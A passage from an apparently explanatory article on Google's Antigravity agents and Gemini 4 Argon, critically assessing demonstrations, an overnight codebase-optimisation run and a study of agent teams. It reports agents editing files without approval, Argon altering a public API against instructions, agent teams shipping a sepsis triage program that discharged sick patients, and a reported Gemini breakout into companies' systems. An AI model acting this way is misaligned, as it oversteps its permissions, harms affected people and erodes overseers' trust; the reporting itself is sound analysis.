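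Within days, Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues, who study how to test AI on long real-world tasks, published an analysis of the claim. Google had not released the prompt, code or logs, so they could judge only its description of the run. They gave Google credit for publishing the cost and token count, which many companies leave out of such demonstrations.

They called the claim of a "single prompt" misleading because of the many thousands of lines of instructions. This is a little severe, since those lines seem to be the standing instructions for the seven roles, which the team says it also supplies to users of "/teamwork-preview", and the single prompt is the request that a person typed. But the researchers are right to ask whether the team refined the instructions while it practised on operating systems, which nobody outside Google can tell without seeing the text. If it did, the result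 would be a poor guide to how the agents handle other work.

The number of failed attempts is also unknown. The team described one earlier run, the first complete build. It finished suspiciously fast because the agents were consulting records of past runs that the team had forgotten to clear. The team added safeguards and started again. The $916.92 therefore covers only the successful run, not the earlier runs or the salaries of the engineers who prepared them. Google did not define what counted as human help, or report whether anyone had to restart or approve something during the 12 hours.

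The most serious gap concerns originality. Small operating systems are a standard university exercise, and many are free to read online. The team raised this objection and answered it with a second project, a small playable version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games. This answer is weak because programmers have published versions of AlphaZero too. Comparing the agents' code with public teaching systems would be a better answer. Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that even if the comparison showed no copying, the many examples in the model's training could have made the task easier.

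They nevertheless concluded that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader objected in the comments that Google had released too little information to support even that. The objection has some force, because the harness restarts stuck subagents automatically and Google didn't say how often this happened. The demonstration does make it plausible that agents with a well-prepared harness can assemble a large program of a familiar kind and get it to run, which is a narrower claim than that they can cheaply replace a software company.

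### A rushed release

The existing Antigravity IDE updated itself to the new Antigravity 2.0 application, which had no code editor. The update was supposed to ask users whether they wanted to keep the IDE as well, but this went wrong for some. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected reports of missing terminals and wiped configurations, some from people in the middle of a project.

Gergely Orosz, a former software engineer who writes a widely read newsletter, had the same trouble. Orosz (2026) wrote in *The Pulse* that he had installed 2.0 next to his old copy, clicked "Restart to update" in the old one, and ended up with two applications, neither of them an IDE. He called the upgrade "rushed, sloppy, and poorly thought out" and suspected that Google had hurried to meet its conference date.

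He also passed on other developers' complaints that Gemini 3.5 Flash edited files without asking and that the $100-a-month plan's daily quota could run out in minutes. He doesn't say how often either problem occurred. The unapproved edits matter more, because they undermine the plans and reviews Antigravity relies on.

Orosz objected most strongly to Google's treatment of people who used Gemini CLI, its open-source terminal tool. Google offered the new model only in the closed-source Antigravity CLI, which lacked a connection that other companies' editors relied on, and he found no way to carry over existing settings. According to mcp.directory's *Antigravity 2.0* (2026), personal users would lose Gemini CLI on 18 June, while business customers on certain plans could keep it. In their summary, Mohan and Kilpatrick had written only that Google would "encourage" users to migrate.

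Mohan replied to the complaints about the missing editor within days. He said on X that the team had never intended to remove support for the IDE and should have been clearer, according to PiunikaWeb. An update added an "Open IDE" button and a tool for restoring old settings, though some users were still missing projects. His explanation fits the launch post, which recommended that developers keep the IDE. But the post also called 2.0 "the future" and promised only that people's workflows would not change "right away", so users had some reason to worry. By September, the Google documentation containing *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* also included a migration guide for Gemini CLI users and listed extensions for five other code editors.

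Google had also lowered the usage limits of its AI Pro plan that week. After an outcry, Mohan tripled the Gemini limits for paying Antigravity users, and a day later he tripled them again. Mohan (2026) wrote on X that people were worried about reaching their weekly limit "after a couple work sessions". Android Authority's *Google gives Antigravity users another major Gemini quota boost* (2026) put the total increase at ninefold, but several users said they still had less than before the cut. If they were right, the cut had left them with less than a ninth of their old allowance.

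The agent teams used quota faster than anything else in the product. At launch Google restricted "/teamwork-preview" to the $200-a-month plan and warned that even those subscribers could use up a week's allowance on a couple of tasks, or before finishing the first. On 4 June Mohan (2026) opened the command to all paid plans, writing that users had built impressive projects with teams of more than 100 subagents. He also warned, "Beware that it can consume lots of tokens." The cheaper AI Pro plan had a twentieth of the top plan's allowance.

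## Long unattended runs and Gemini 4 (July to December 2026)

Mohan's latest public statement is in Schneider's article of 30 November 2026, where, according to Google's description, he explains how autonomous agents and Gemini 4 "are reshaping everyday software engineering". Everyday engineering is mostly work on existing programs that other people depend on, so it tests agents differently than building an operating system from an empty project, as Antigravity's agents did in May.

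Google introduced Gemini 4 on 30 September with a model called Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, presented it as a model for "real-world coding", office work and cyber defence. Two weeks later, Google published a trial of Argon on a large existing program.

### An overnight run on existing code

In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) had the model work on the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's open-source framework for building agents. They are two software engineers and a marketer at Google Cloud, and their claims are not Mohan's. They complained that most demonstrations start from an empty folder, so a working engineer learns very little from them. ADK has about 205,000 lines of Python code in nearly 800 files, and 16,892 unit tests, each of which checks one small piece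 of the program.

The task was to make ADK faster. This is hard for a model because the cause of a delay is often in a different file from where the delay shows up, and a faster version of one function can break others that rely on it. Argon's prompt was a single paragraph with three requirements: ADK had to "add no noticeable overhead to any agent", its public API (the functions and data formats that other people's programs rely on) had to stay unchanged, and each change had to be backed by a test.

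Argon first worked for about two hours without any guidance on how the ADK team writes and reviews code. It wrote a speed test within seven minutes, and spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it edited any of ADK's code. It found real causes of delay, and some of its code was kept in the final version. But it ran only 216 unit tests, about 1.3% of the total. It also left the speed measurements out of its summary, missed some unusual cases in its new copying code and slightly changed a public data format.

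Weale and colleagues attribute these faults to Argon's lack of information about the team's conventions. That is fair for the missing measurements, since nobody had asked for them in the prompt. It seems too lenient for the data format, because the prompt included an instruction to leave the public API alone.

For the second attempt, the engineers put the team's guidelines into the project as short files that the agent could open when needed. They added two sentences to the prompt, asking for one pull request (a proposed set of changes for people to review) with before-and-after measurements and telling the agent not to merge it. They ran the job in Antigravity with the "/goal" command. Their screenshot shows a replay in the public version of Antigravity, made to hide details of an internal workspace, so the original run probably took place in Google's own setup.

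The "/goal" command makes Antigravity keep the user's original wording each time a conversation gets too long and the harness replaces its older parts with a summary. Otherwise, the summary can lose a condition such as "keep the public API unchanged", and the agent may then work for hours towards a slightly different goal.

Argon started at 9:11 p.m. and worked for 11 hours without human help. It read 12 guideline files, then measured ADK's speed on four jobs, including a 200-step conversation and an application in which 20 subagents hand tasks to one another. It was still checking its own changes three minutes before the end. It found a bug in a cache it had written for the multi-agent case, reran all 16,892 tests and stopped.

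### Two changes accepted, four rejected

The pull request proposed six optimisations across 32 files. Human reviewers accepted two and rejected four. The agent had already run the full set of tests, so a clean test run was not enough to satisfy the maintainers. Neither accepted change appears to include the cache that Argon repaired in the last minutes.

One accepted change altered how ADK loads a session's history, which it does at every step. The old code copied the entire stored conversation and then picked out the events the caller wanted. Argon's version picks out those events first and copies only them, using a faster copying routine. This cut preparation time by about 40% after both 50 and 150 turns.

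Because the proportional reduction is the same at both lengths, the work takes less time, but that time still grows with the length of the conversation much as it did before. A 40% cut leaves 60% of the delay, and whether that meets the goal of "no noticeable overhead" depends on how long the original delay was.

In its description of the post, Google claims the run made ADK "40% faster in long sessions", which is misleading. InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) more precisely limits the figure to session preparation, and to sessions held in the computer's memory. An agent built with ADK also has to wait for its model to answer. If preparation took 0.1 seconds and the model took 5 (invented figures), the change would shorten the step from 5.1 seconds to 5.06, or by less than 1%. That would help a company that runs millions of steps,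 but few users would notice it.

The other accepted change made ADK start faster. Loading ADK used to load its code for live audio and video, web servers and performance tracing, even for an agent that only handles text. Argon postponed loading these parts until a program needs them, which made the first load 21% faster. Programmers have long used this technique, but it was hard to apply across a large program without breaking anything, and Weale and colleagues credit Argon with tracing the connections through 40 files.

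### The human work around the run

People did a good deal of work before and after the 11 unattended hours. They chose the goal, diagnosed the faults of the first attempt, supplied the guidelines and judged the agent's six proposals, rejecting four. This fits the division of labour Mohan described in November 2025, in which a person picks the tasks and judges the results.

The ADK run is better evidence than the operating system demonstration in that its prompts, guidelines and final code are public, so any programmer can look at what changed. It is still a single case, and Google picked it to promote a new model.

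It also bears on Mohan's advice that whatever engineers build around a model soon loses its value. The same model did visibly better work the second time, with guidelines and "/goal". The engineers changed both at once and also lengthened the prompt, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped more. The guidelines record one team's preferences, such as which parts of the code count as private. A smarter model would still have to learn those preferences, so guidelines may keep their value longer than software that makes up for a weak memory.

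Many senior engineers would go further. In June 2026 the software consultancy Thoughtworks and the programmer Martin Fowler brought technologists and executives together in Switzerland. According to Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), participants repeatedly described the harness as more important than the model or the prompt. They also concluded that verifying code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck, because agents produce code "far faster than any team can trust it". These are opinions from a three-day meeting, and Thoughtworks sells advice on such problems. The ADK run fits the second conclusion rather well, since the agent produced six changes in a night and the team then had to work out which two it wanted.

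Participants also warned that company boards were making large bets on agents based on sellers' demonstrations, while engineers saw a growing list of unsolved problems with checking and security.

### Researchers and office workers

Google has also used Antigravity's agent teams for research. On 13 November 2026, Google Research published *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*, in which Vahab Mirrokni, a vice-president there, reported work on open problems in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering. He wrote that all of the work was "done in collaboration with human experts". Solving an open problem is a stronger sign of ability than rebuilding a familiar kind of program, because there is no finished answer to copy. But collaboration can mean that a chemist checked the final result or that she supplied the central idea, and the agents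 would have worked much less independently in the second case.

A larger group of new users were office workers who don't program. On 9 November Google launched a Knowledge Work layout for them. The Antigravity team wrote that tens of thousands of Google employees outside software engineering, in departments such as sales, finance and law, relied on the product every week. Google's staff presumably get Antigravity free, so the number shows wide use but not how much time the product saves. The team insisted that software development would remain at the product's core.

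The layout is meant to spare these users Git worktrees, terminal panes and line-by-line code comparisons. That makes sense for someone who wants a sales report, but a programmer would use those things to check the agent's work. A financial analyst can judge the finished report well, probably better than a programmer could, but she is less likely to notice if the script behind it dropped every row with a missing date.

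### How much Google's own engineers still do

In October, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. If an engineer explains what is wrong with a model's first two attempts and the model then writes every line of the final change, that change counts as AI-written in the first figure and as needing a human in the second. "Steer or contribute" covers both a one-sentence correction and a day of joint work, so the 88% doesn't show how much human time the changes took.

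Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". In November 2025, Mohan argued that when tools speed up one part of the work, the remaining parts limit the overall pace. This helps explain how the finding can be true while AI writes most of the code. Suppose all code changes take equal effort, the 12% made without human help now take no time, and the other 88% take as long as before. Coding would then be about 1.14 times as fast (1 / 0.88). The real gain must be larger, because agents also save time on changes that people steer. But AI research also requires choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them, and faster coding does little to speed up either.

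By late November Google had released four Gemini 4 models, and Kavukcuoglu was more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links self-improvement to the faster release schedule.

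His statement is newer than the October finding, and the situation may have changed as the models improved. His statement is also vaguer, because AI can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, for example if each further improvement has become harder to find. Frequent releases are weak evidence either way, since a company can divide the same progress among more models.

### When no agent checks the whole

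Google argues for agent teams on the assumption that agents with separate roles will check one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams can be less careful than a single agent running on the same model. The researchers, from Harvard, the Constellation Institute and Anthropic, tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in their own harness. They did not test Gemini or Antigravity.

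In one of the two software tasks, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis.

Nobody could meet both goals. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which costs 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms. The budget covers treatment for at most 14 people, so the program would send home at least half of those with sepsis. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

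The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model. In the team, a project manager divided the job equally in number among eight coders, giving each one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. A model's result on this task was a poor guide to its result on the second, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

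Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When a coder did see the harm, it was often outside that coder's part of the job. A statistical analysis across the five models supports this explanation. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

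Another Claude model read the transcripts and decided whether each behaviour had occurred. The researchers had already told it how many patients the program missed, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. The best remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements at the start and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any file.

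Like the study's project manager, the Orchestrator in Antigravity's large teams divides the work and writes no code. These teams also have protections that the study's basic nine-agent team lacked, including the Critic and the final audit. It is unclear whether these would close the gap. The Auditor looks for faked results, but a program can contain none and still send half the sepsis patients home.

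### Mohan and the wider risks of AI

Google's safety report on Argon has a chapter on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, and an assessment of how far the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. These are the company's judgements, and nothing connects them to Mohan. In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

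In the published excerpts from his podcast interviews and his quoted posts on X, Mohan does not discuss the dangers of advanced AI, alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend) or regulation. He comes closest to discussing jobs in the April interview with Kleiner Perkins, where he spoke of a maximum team size, and in his hope that single developers will build entire companies. Both remarks imply that a given product will need fewer programmers, but he does not say in either whether there will be enough new products to employ the rest.
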